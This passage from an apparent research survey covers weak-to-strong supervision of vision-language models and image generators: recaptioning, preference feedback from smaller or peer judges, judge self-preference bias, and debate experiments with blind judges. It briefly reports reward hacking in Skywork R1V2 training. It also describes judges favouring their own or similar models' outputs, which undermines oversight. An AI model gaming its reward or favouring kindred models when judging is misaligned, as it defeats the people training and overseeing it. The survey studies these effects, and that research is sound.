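Caption length matters more for image generators. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained generators on different mixtures of short and long machine-written captions and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts about objects, colors and counts. A generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17, and one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. When a language model expanded the prompts, the long-caption generator scored 0.73 and the short-caption generator 0.60. Even repeating each short prompt 12 times raised the long-caption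 generator's score from 0.17 to 0.49, so much of its low score came from prompt length rather than content. Their final generator was trained only on long machine-written captions and still performs well, which suggests that image generators don't need the original text for training if the prompts resemble the training captions.

A single captioner also tends to phrase things the same way. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that machine-written captions for videos improved retrieval but hurt classification. The researchers suspected repetitive phrasing, so they had a small language model rewrite the captions to vary the wording. Another remedy is to use several captioners. *MONET* (2026) compares four image generators, each trained on one captioner's text, with a fifth trained on a mixture of all four. The mixture gave the best match between images and prompts, but the worst FID, 8.0 compared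 with 5.2 for the best single captioner. The test prompts came from all four captioners, so only the fifth generator was trained on every style in the test.

Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, consider it unclear whether machine-written captions can fully replace web text. One compromise is to replace only the bad text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers kept web captions that matched their images well by a CLIP-based score and replaced the rest with machine-written ones.

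### A model that trains on its own captions

BLIP uses its captioner once. In *VILA²*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the process with an NVIDIA vision-language model. They pretrained the model on web text and fine-tuned it on a smaller, better set of questions and instructions about images. The model then wrote long descriptions of its own pretraining images, and they trained a new model from scratch with these descriptions added. The new model wrote the captions for the next round.

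The table shows results from a test on 5% of the pretraining data. POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, so a model that reports objects that aren't there scores badly. The other three benchmarks contain general questions about images, questions about text in images, and college-level problems.

| Round | Words per caption | General questions (VQAv2) | Text in images (TextVQA) | Imagined objects (POPE) | College problems (MMMU) |
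|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 12 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 84.2 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 101 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 84.6 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 117 | 80.8 | 63.5 | 84.7 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 127 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 126 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 85.0 | 35.0 |

Most of the gains came by the second round, and they stopped after the third. Training longer on the old captions did not help, so the improvement came from the new ones. The new captions probably helped because the model's fine-tuning data was better than its web text. Each round applies what the model learned from that data to many more images, and after a few rounds there is little left to pass on.

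Keeping the original web text mattered here too. When Fang and colleagues replaced it completely with the new description in the first round, the POPE score fell from 84.2 to 81.0, meaning the model hallucinated objects more often. When they used both texts together, the score rose to 85.0. Using both also gave better scores on seven of the eight benchmarks in this comparison.

Later rounds may have reduced invented details, but the evidence is modest. Eleven people compared captions for 200 images without knowing which model wrote them, and chose the caption with fewer invented details. They preferred later captions to first-round ones 54.6% of the time and to third-round ones 48.3% of the time. In an example that Fang and colleagues use to show improvement, the first caption includes a basket that isn't on the cyclist's bike, and the third doesn't. But the cyclist's jacket is blue in the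 first caption, gray in the second and black in the third. The web text also identified him as Boris Johnson, while the machine-written captions describe him as "a man".

To get further gains, the team added new information by fine-tuning a copy of the third-round model on a million questions about where objects are. The questions were made from three-dimensional scans with known positions. The fine-tuned copy then wrote the next captions, and the model trained on them improved on five of eight benchmarks. Its TextVQA score, for example, rose from 63.7 to 65.0.

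They also used captions from 8-billion-parameter models to train a 40-billion-parameter model, a suitable pairing of sizes for a weak-to-strong experiment. They report that the larger model improved too, but they compare its benchmark results mainly with those of other companies' models, so it is hard to tell how much the captions contributed.

### Do larger captioners produce better students?

The most systematic comparison is by Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*. They had ten captioners with 1 to 38 billion parameters describe the same images, then trained otherwise identical student models on each set of captions. They did this for four kinds of student. Two were vision-language models built on language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were pretrained image generators that received further training, including Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters.

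They scored the captioners separately, on 300 images with long human-written captions that they had broken down into lists of facts. A language model compared each machine-written caption with the list and marked every fact as right, wrong or not mentioned:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}{\text{all facts}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

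If a picture has 100 listed facts and a caption mentions 60 of them, 48 correctly, the caption's coverage is 60% and its precision is 80%. An invented object doesn't lower precision unless it contradicts something on the list, so the measure misses some hallucinations.

The last two columns give the average benchmark scores of the students.

| Captioner | Coverage | Precision | Vision-language students | Image generators |
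|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.2 | 83.5 | 60.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.2 | 81.1 | 60.8 | 72.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.6 | 77.7 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 45.0 | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 65.6 |
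| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 43.5 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 65.4 |

A captioner's size matters less than its model family. Captions from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model produced better image generators and better vision-language models than captions from the 38-billion-parameter InternVL model. Within a family, larger captioners usually produced slightly better image generators, but not consistently better vision-language models.

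Liu and colleagues conclude that coverage matters most for vision-language models and precision for image generators. The result for generators is convincing because the two least precise captioners produced by far the worst generators, and the pattern continues among the other eight. The result for vision-language models is less convincing because it is based on ten captioners and small differences between students. The larger LLaVA captioner had the lowest coverage, yet its students beat those of all four InternVL captioners.

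Other recent work emphasizes the captioner's ability to write at length. Zeng and colleagues compared five captioners with 2 to 30 billion parameters and found that the choice greatly affected image generators and that better captions tended to be longer. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), replacing an 8-billion-parameter captioner with a weaker one of 2 billion made the student less robust on 11 of 16 datasets. The two sets of captions matched their images about equally well as measured by CLIP, but the weaker captioner's were shorter. *Lens* (2026) compares three small generators that differ only in their training captions, and the one trained on dense captions produced the best images.

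Small captioners are good enough for some large projects. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images, uses a captioner with 4 billion parameters, chosen as the best compromise between quality and speed.

### What it would mean to surpass a captioner

PGR is undefined for a captioner and an image generator because one produces text from images and the other produces images from text, so they have no common score. DALL-E 3 is better than its captioner at generating images only because the captioner can't generate them.

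The problem disappears if the student can also write captions. BLIP's captioner was essentially the model in the first row of the BLIP table, which scored 102.2 for captioning after fine-tuning on COCO. The new model scored 105.1 after the same fine-tuning, so it surpassed its captioner, with help from the filter and human-written captions. Liu and colleagues' vision-language students could provide a stricter test, because some of them are larger than the models that captioned their images. Scoring the students' own captions for coverage and precision would show whether a student of a 1-billion-parameter captioner describes pictures better than that captioner.

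One could compare the error rates of an image generator and its captioner on a single kind of fact. Suppose a captioner confuses left and right in 30% of its captions, and a generator trained on them puts objects on the wrong side in only 10% of its images. The generator would have averaged out many of the captioner's mistakes, as a classifier can with random label errors. Betker and colleagues describe recaptioning as an averaging operation, but they don't report error rates for their captioner or their generator. A high error rate in the generator wouldn't prove that it had learned its mistakes from the captions, because generators also make mistakes for other reasons.

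Measuring a ceiling would be more useful, and it requires only training the same generator on careful human captions for the same images. Fang and colleagues put the price of human relabeling at $36 per thousand images. At that rate, captions for the 100,000 images that Liu and colleagues used to train Qwen-Image would cost $3,600. Long, carefully checked captions would cost considerably more, but a research group could probably still afford them.

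## Smaller and peer models giving feedback to multimodal models

A model can also supervise another model by judging its answers instead of writing labels or captions for it. In preference training, developers sample several answers from a vision-language model to the same question about an image, have a person or another model rank them, and train the original model to make the preferred answers more likely. The usual aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements about things that aren't in the image.

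A widely used loss for this is direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

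Many teams have had GPT-4V or another strong commercial model rank answers, which amounts to distillation. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used open models instead, including one that judged its own answers.

### Checking answers claim by claim

RLAIF-V repeats five steps:

1. The student answers each prompt several times. Only the random seed changes between answers.
2. A language model splits every answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. A claim that a clock reads 11:20 becomes the question of whether it does.
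3. The labeler, a vision-language model, answers each question from the image. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
4. Each answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims. Two answers to the same prompt with different scores can form a training pair, and the team keeps at most two pairs per prompt.
5. The student trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated student writes the answers for the next round.

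Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. Fresh answers matter because the student's mistakes change as it trains, and training on old pairs would keep correcting mistakes it no longer makes.

Two answers sampled from the same model under the same conditions have a similar style, so the main difference the student can learn from is their accuracy. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones that people had corrected. The corrected answers were more accurate, but the share of the student's answers that mentioned an absent object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. The student had probably learned to imitate features of the human writing that were unrelated to accuracy.

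### Larger labelers, peers and self-labeling

The table shows the percentage of answers with a hallucination before and after training. Object HalBench automatically checks image descriptions for objects that aren't in the image. For MHumanEval, people check 146 answers for any kind of hallucination.

| Labeler | Student | Object HalBench, before | After | MHumanEval, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
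| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 54.5 | 10.5 | 67.1 | 44.5 |
| OmniLMM, 12B | The same OmniLMM | 19.4 | 4.5 | 52.7 | 35.6 |

GPT-4V scored 13.6% and 45.9% on these tests, so both students hallucinated less than GPT-4V. The 7-billion-parameter student also did better than its labeler, which scored 12.6% and 53.4%. That isn't weak-to-strong generalization, because the labeler is the more capable model. It scored 51.6 on MMStar, a test of varied questions about images, while the trained student scored 35.4.

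Yu and colleagues also tried OmniLMM as a labeler for LLaVA 1.5, which is the closest they came to feedback from a peer. The next table compares OmniLMM with other sources of feedback for the same student. Agreement is how often people considered the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one.

| Feedback for LLaVA 1.5, 7B | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
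| None | – | 54.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, judging whole answers | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4V, from an existing dataset | 92.3 | 37.9 |

The peer's feedback worked, though less well than the larger model's. OmniLMM is not quite a peer, since it is larger than the student and hallucinated much less before any training. The agreement figures are probably rough, because all three for RLAIF-V's own methods correspond to whole numbers out of 30, which suggests a small sample.

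Two of these cases have a stronger model supervising a weaker one, and OmniLMM's feedback to itself is self-training, so none of them is weak supervision. The self-training result is still relevant to weak-to-strong generalization because the student improved a lot without a stronger model judging the answers.

### Why a claim is easier to check than an answer is to write

The 34-billion-parameter labeler was very good at judging single claims but nearly useless at judging whole answers. A long answer mixes true and false statements, so the labeler has to find the false ones and weigh them against everything else. A question about a single claim, such as one about a clock, concerns one part of the image and has two possible answers.

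Writing a description is also harder than checking one because the model's earlier text can mislead it. A model that has just described a stove and a sink may add a refrigerator because kitchens usually have one. A labeler asked only whether there is a refrigerator doesn't have that earlier text. This probably helps a model catch some of its own mistakes.

The ranking can also be right when some of the checks are wrong. Suppose one answer has four false claims and another has one, and the labeler has a 75% chance of catching each false claim and never rejects a true one. If its misses are independent, it ranks the pair correctly 96% of the time and in the wrong order 0.3% of the time. The rest are ties, which the method discards.

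But when a model checks itself, its errors are probably not independent. If OmniLMM always mistakes a certain breed of dog for a wolf, it will write "wolf" and then accept that claim when checking it. Claim-by-claim checking can't remove such systematic errors, and OmniLMM still hallucinated in over a third of its MHumanEval answers after training.

Judging and answering seem to draw on related skills. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model only to judge which answers people or models prefer also improved the model's own answers, by an average of 5.7% across 26 benchmarks.

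### Smaller reward models for larger students

Few studies seem to use a smaller vision-language model to train a larger one. One clear example is *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used its scores to build preference pairs for the 38-billion-parameter base model of Skywork R1V2. They also tried two ordinary vision-language models as judges. The table shows the student's accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images.

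| Source of the preferences | MathVista (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 71.8 | 2.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B | 73.5 | 4.3 |

The small judges helped, but this isn't a full weak-to-strong experiment. Wang and colleagues don't report the judges' own MathVista scores, so the judges are known to be weaker only in size. There is also no ceiling from which to calculate a PGR. The reward model was trained on GPT-4o's judgments and about 50,000 human comparisons on scientific problems, so some of its knowledge comes from stronger sources. Using the two ordinary models as judges is a cleaner test, and it produced modest gains.

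The student may also have learned something other than better mathematics. If it already knew how to solve a problem, it could gain accuracy just by rambling less. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the reward model scores two correct answers to a geometry problem at 5.86 and −15.5. The lower-scoring answer repeats itself and keeps saying "wait". *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with this reward model greatly reduced repetitive reasoning.

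Chris and colleagues also found that too much training on the reward lowered accuracy. With one setting of the threshold for preference learning, accuracy on the college-level problems of MMMU peaked at 73.6% after 750 steps and fell to 68.9% by step 2,420. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. The effect resembles the overfitting to weak labels in Burns and colleagues' language experiments. A stricter threshold made training more stable.

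Critics can also help larger models without training them. *VRPRM* (2025) uses a critic to pick the best of eight answers from InternVL2.5 models of different sizes. The average score of the 38-billion-parameter model on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 72.0. However, the critic only selects among answers the larger model has already written.

A proper test would be fairly easy to design. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* runs the standard three-model experiment with reward models for text, and someone could do the same with images. The results may well be modest, since reward modeling had some of the weaker results in the 2023 experiments on text.

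### How accurate the judges are

VL-RewardBench tests judges on 1,250 examples, each with a better and a worse answer about an image. The table shows the accuracy Wang and colleagues report, in percent. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Judge | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 47.8 | 46.8 | 63.5 | 51.6 |
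| InternVL3, 8B | 60.6 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| InternVL3, 78B | 67.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 |

Training a model to judge helps much more than making it larger. The Skywork model was built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored 21 points higher than the Qwen model ten times its size. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports almost the same overall score for Skywork, 72.98%. Skywork's lead on hallucination is to be expected, because its training data included RLAIF-V's preference pairs.

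This judge is slightly less accurate on reasoning than the Qwen model it started from, yet it produced the larger gain on MathVista. This fits the suspicion that some of the gain came from tidier answers, but with only three judges, the result could also be chance.

Several scores are below 50%, which suggests that these judges systematically prefer the wrong kind of answer. The benchmark contains deliberately difficult cases, so the same judges probably do better on ordinary ones.

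Newer judges have also had trouble. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, which includes judgments of edited images, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 70% to 76% accuracy and the best open models about 64%, according to *MJ1* (2026). Stronger models released since then probably judge better. *MJ1* also describes a judge that, during training, chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was right equally often. Rewarding consistent verdicts largely removed this bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes another fault, informativeness bias, in which a judge favors the more informative answer even if the image doesn't support it.

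### Judges that favor similar models

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions. A model could score its own captions highly because they are good, so Koyama and colleagues adjusted for how generous each judge was and compared each judge's scores for a model's captions with the other judges' scores for the same captions.

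All 12 judges favored their own captions. When they had no human captions to refer to, each scored its own captions between 0.86 and 3.03 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. Models built on the Qwen language models also tended to favor one another. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks.

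Combining five judges greatly reduced the bias. The combined scores for every model's captions were between 0.90 standard deviations below the average and 0.67 above it, and they matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's did. The experiment covers only short captions, so the bias may differ for longer answers.

On text, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, showed that judges favor other models that resemble them, not just themselves. They measured how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

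$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

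RLAIF-V avoids part of this problem because both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a labeler's bias toward the student's style favors both about equally. Shared mistakes remain a problem, since a labeler that also mistakes the pile of wood for beehives will mark the claim as correct.

Similarity to the supervisor also limits what a student can learn. In weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of language models, Goel and colleagues found larger gains on tasks where supervisor and student differed more. This suggests a smaller model from another family could be a more useful judge than the student itself, if it is accurate enough.

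### Fewer hallucinations or fewer claims?

A model's hallucination rate can fall because it recognizes objects more accurately or because it mentions fewer of them. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of not being in the image, an answer that mentions ten objects has a 40% chance of containing a hallucination, and one that mentions five has a 23% chance. The share of answers with a hallucination nearly halves, although the model is no better at recognizing objects.

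Shorter answers can't explain all of RLAIF-V's results. Object HalBench also reports the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, which wouldn't change in this example. That share fell from 27.8% to 5.2% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 10.9% to 2.9% for OmniLMM. But a model could also lower this share by mentioning only the objects that are easiest to see.

RLAIF-V's scoring rule rewards such caution. An answer with 19 true claims and one false claim scores −1, so it loses to an answer with a single true claim, which scores 0. Yu and colleagues also tried the percentage of rejected claims, which would reduce this advantage. Scores based on the percentage agreed with people less often, 83.3% of the time compared with 96.7%, and the student trained on them hallucinated about twice as often.

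They countered this by dropping pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than a word. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured the lengths independently. The preferred answer was longer in 45% of RLAIF-V's pairs, by an average of 17 tokens (words or parts of words), and shorter in 55%, by an average of 14, so the differences almost exactly cancel out. *IRIS* (2026), a later method in which a model learns from its own feedback, also filters its pairs by length.

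Answers of equal length can still differ in content. The labeler never checks opinions, so a student could keep its answers long by replacing facts with remarks about a picture's atmosphere.

Tests of helpfulness suggest that training didn't make the answers uninformative. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with GPT-4V's, using a detailed written description of each image. After training, OmniLMM's win rate rose from 44.7% to 58.1% for trustworthiness and from 18.5% to 28.3% overall. The overall rate is still low, which shows that answers with fewer hallucinations than GPT-4V's can be much less useful.

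Wadhawan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model on ten benchmarks. Its score on open-ended questions in LLaVA-in-the-Wild rose from 64.8 to 73.1, but six of the ten scores fell. The largest drop, from 85.9 to 78.9, was on POPE, whose questions test whether a model imagines objects. The model may have become too cautious and denied objects that were there, but Yu and colleagues report that accuracy on AMBER, another set of such questions, rose from 73.5% to 76.8%. Wadhawan and colleagues were also comparing RLAIF-V with their own method.

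The coverage and precision scores that Liu and colleagues used for captions would help show which of the two explanations is right. If the trained model's descriptions covered as many facts as before and a larger share of their claims were correct, the training would have made the model more accurate. If coverage fell, the model would have avoided some of its mistakes by leaving things out.

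## Judges that cannot see the image

A supervisor can be weak because it lacks information. A text-only language model may reason well about a photograph once someone has described it, but it can't check whether the description is true. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising through debate, where two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a less capable judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They had no system more capable than people to test this on, so they gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have.

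### The MNIST debate game

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two players see a digit that the judge can't see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both announce their digits at the start, then take turns revealing one bright pixel each until the judge has 4 or 6. The judge is a small network trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen bright pixels. It scores both announced digits, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

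The table shows, in percent, how often the judge is right with random pixels and how often the honest player wins. In the third column, the liar doesn't have to name a digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, both name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to one digit. If the liar has to say "7", the honest player only needs to show pixels that don't fit a 7. Without that commitment, the honest player has to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same few pixels. The test is still hard for the honest player, because Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if the liar won any of them.

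Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passes easily for an 8, probably because the players can reveal only bright pixels. The honest player could disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules don't allow that.

The players, which were not trained, searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move and used the judge itself to score the results. The game therefore shows how well a judge could do with nearly perfect debaters, and no student learns from the verdicts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier.

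Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win, so keeping quiet amounts to admitting that she is right. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal experiment.

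In both games, a player can choose misleading pixels but can't fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, since two people can't usefully debate a coin flip if nobody reveals the coin.

### Debates about text, and a judge that sees the image

Later debate experiments mostly used text, with debaters showing the judge quotations instead of pixels. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the debaters had read a short story and the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which software checked against the original. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo and the debaters had 8 billion parameters, so the judge's only disadvantage was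 that it had not read the story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the judge couldn't read the source article, debate helped all but the weakest judge. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

The study also included college-level questions about images, taken from the MMMU benchmark. The judge saw the images, so this did not test a blind judge. The judge and the debaters were the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge's accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy when answering directly (p = 0.11).

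### Two vision-language models and a text-only judge

In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid the image from the judge. They used four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step.

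The debates cover only questions on which two models disagree, and each model defends its own answer. Both describe the image. In the first round, they list what they see and argue from it, and in the second they respond to each other. The judge rates every observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and detail, and keeps those with top marks on all three. It then checks whether the remaining observations fit the debater's own description of the image and chooses an answer.

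For comparison, the judge questioned one model at a time, with no opponent. The table shows accuracy in percent on the disputed questions from MMMU, MathVista and MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images.

| Model | Alone | Judge with this model as the only adviser | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
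| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Part of Molmo-O's rise from 30.7% to 59.3% comes from how the questions were selected. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so choosing between their answers at random gives 50%. Across all three datasets, random choice would score about 42%, the average of the first column. The judge scored about 59%, a real improvement of 17 points.

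A harder baseline is to trust the better debater, Qwen2.5-VL, in all its disputes. This gives 55.0%, and debate adds 5.5 points. Using Qwen2.5-VL as the only adviser works almost as well as debate, so the main advantage of debate may be that nobody has to know in advance which model is best.

When one model was much better than the other, the judge made things worse. Adhikari and Lapata give Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME as an example. Their published figures allow a rough estimate of what the judge was up against. MME has 2,374 questions, Qwen2.5-VL answers 82.9% of them correctly and Molmo-O 70.1%, and the two disagree on 670. If both always answer yes or no, Qwen2.5-VL must be right in about

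$$\frac{670 + 2374 \times (0.829 - 0.701)}{2} \approx 487$$

of the disputes, or 73%. A judge that hears one good and one bad argument has to pick the good one at least that often, or it would be better to skip the debate and use Qwen2.5-VL.

### How much of the gain comes from the judge

The judge has over four times as many parameters as each debater and is probably better at reasoning. An earlier version of the abstract describes "weaker" models supervising "stronger" ones, but the published version uses the more accurate terms "blind" and "sighted".

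A model that reasons well can answer many questions about images from descriptions alone, without a debate. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), a text-only model with 14 billion parameters read captions of MME images and answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 67% when told to imagine seeing the scene. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports over 75% on another dataset for a text-only model with 8 billion parameters, when much larger vision-language models wrote the captions. Adhikari and Lapata's judge also receives two descriptions of each image, but they don't test how well it does with the descriptions and without the arguments.

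The judge may also be able to answer the question without the debaters' help. On multiple-choice questions, it can choose an option that neither debater defended, so it can be right when both are wrong. Adhikari and Lapata print an MMMU question that asks how many molecules of saccharin one can make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulfur and 14 nitrogen. Anyone who knows the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the answer is four without looking at the picture. Adhikari and Lapata report that the judge was particularly valuable on MMMU, where all the debaters did badly. One would expect a judge that can already answer some of the questions to help most there, with or without a debate.

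Three more measurements would separate these effects: the judge's accuracy from the question alone, its accuracy from the question and both descriptions, and how often it chose an answer of its own. Repeating the debates with a 7-billion-parameter judge would show whether the method works without a stronger reasoner. PGR can't be calculated without the judge's own score, which is the supervisor score in the formula.

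### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. The 32-billion-parameter model rewrote each verdict as an explanation, as if written by someone who could see the image, and the researchers fine-tuned four vision-language models to produce these explanations. Each test used a dataset left out of the training. The table gives accuracy in percent over all three datasets.

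| Student | Before | Trained on single-adviser verdicts | Trained on debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

All four students improved with debate verdicts, even though the judge was wrong in about 40% of the debates. Most of the gain is on MME, which makes up 63% of the questions. LLaVA-OneVision rose from 74.6% to 85.4% on MME but only from 68.5% to 70.2% on MathVista, where Qwen2-VL dropped from 56.7% to 53.0%.

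The students had seen none of the MME questions, so they must have learned something general, most likely the habit of describing the image and reasoning about it before answering. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL improves by about 18% on questions about where objects are just by writing captions first and answering from them. If the students learned this habit, the experiment is closer to distillation from a larger reasoning model than to weak-to-strong generalization. Training a student on equally long explanations of randomly chosen answers would show how much the verdicts matter.

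The explanations may also teach students to invent details, because the model that writes them has never seen the image but is told to write as if it had. In one printed example, it explains that a black umbrella partly hides a blue one "due to the angle and positioning".

### LLaVA's training data

Text-only models had already supervised a vision-language model in 2023, by writing its training data. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to train the first LLaVA model to hold conversations about images, but little suitable data existed. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 human-written captions of COCO photographs and a list of the objects in each one, with their bounding-box coordinates. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as if it could see the photograph. This produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers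 that require reasoning.

A text-only GPT-4 also graded LLaVA's answers against reference answers that GPT-4 had written from the images' captions and bounding boxes. On 90 questions about 30 images, LLaVA's score was 85.1% of the reference answers' score, compared with 21.5% without the new training data. Because GPT-4 also wrote the training data, some of this gain may come from LLaVA learning to write like GPT-4.

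GPT-4 could not see the images here, but its information was reliable because people had written the captions and drawn the boxes. It had no access to details they left out. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that data written from text descriptions limits how well a model understands fine detail, and instead uses GPT-4V, which can see the images, to write the data.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to having a weak supervisor improve a stronger model. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA scored 90.92% after training on the correct answers, and text-only GPT-4 scored 82.69%. Whenever the two disagreed, GPT-4 received both answers and made the final choice, which raised accuracy to 92.53%. On questions that come with an image, accuracy rose from 88.00% to 88.99%, although GPT-4 alone got only 70.75% of those right. Liu and colleagues explain that some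 of these questions don't need the image, and that GPT-4 can identify them and correct LLaVA's mistakes.

Two methods from 2025 test image descriptions using a model that cannot see the image. In *Visionary-R1*, a vision-language model describes an image, and its own language component then tries to answer the question from the description alone. The reward encourages descriptions that contain enough information to do this. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* does much the same. This kind of test is well suited to detecting missing information, but it won't detect a false detail that has no bearing on the question.

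### What a judge can check without the image

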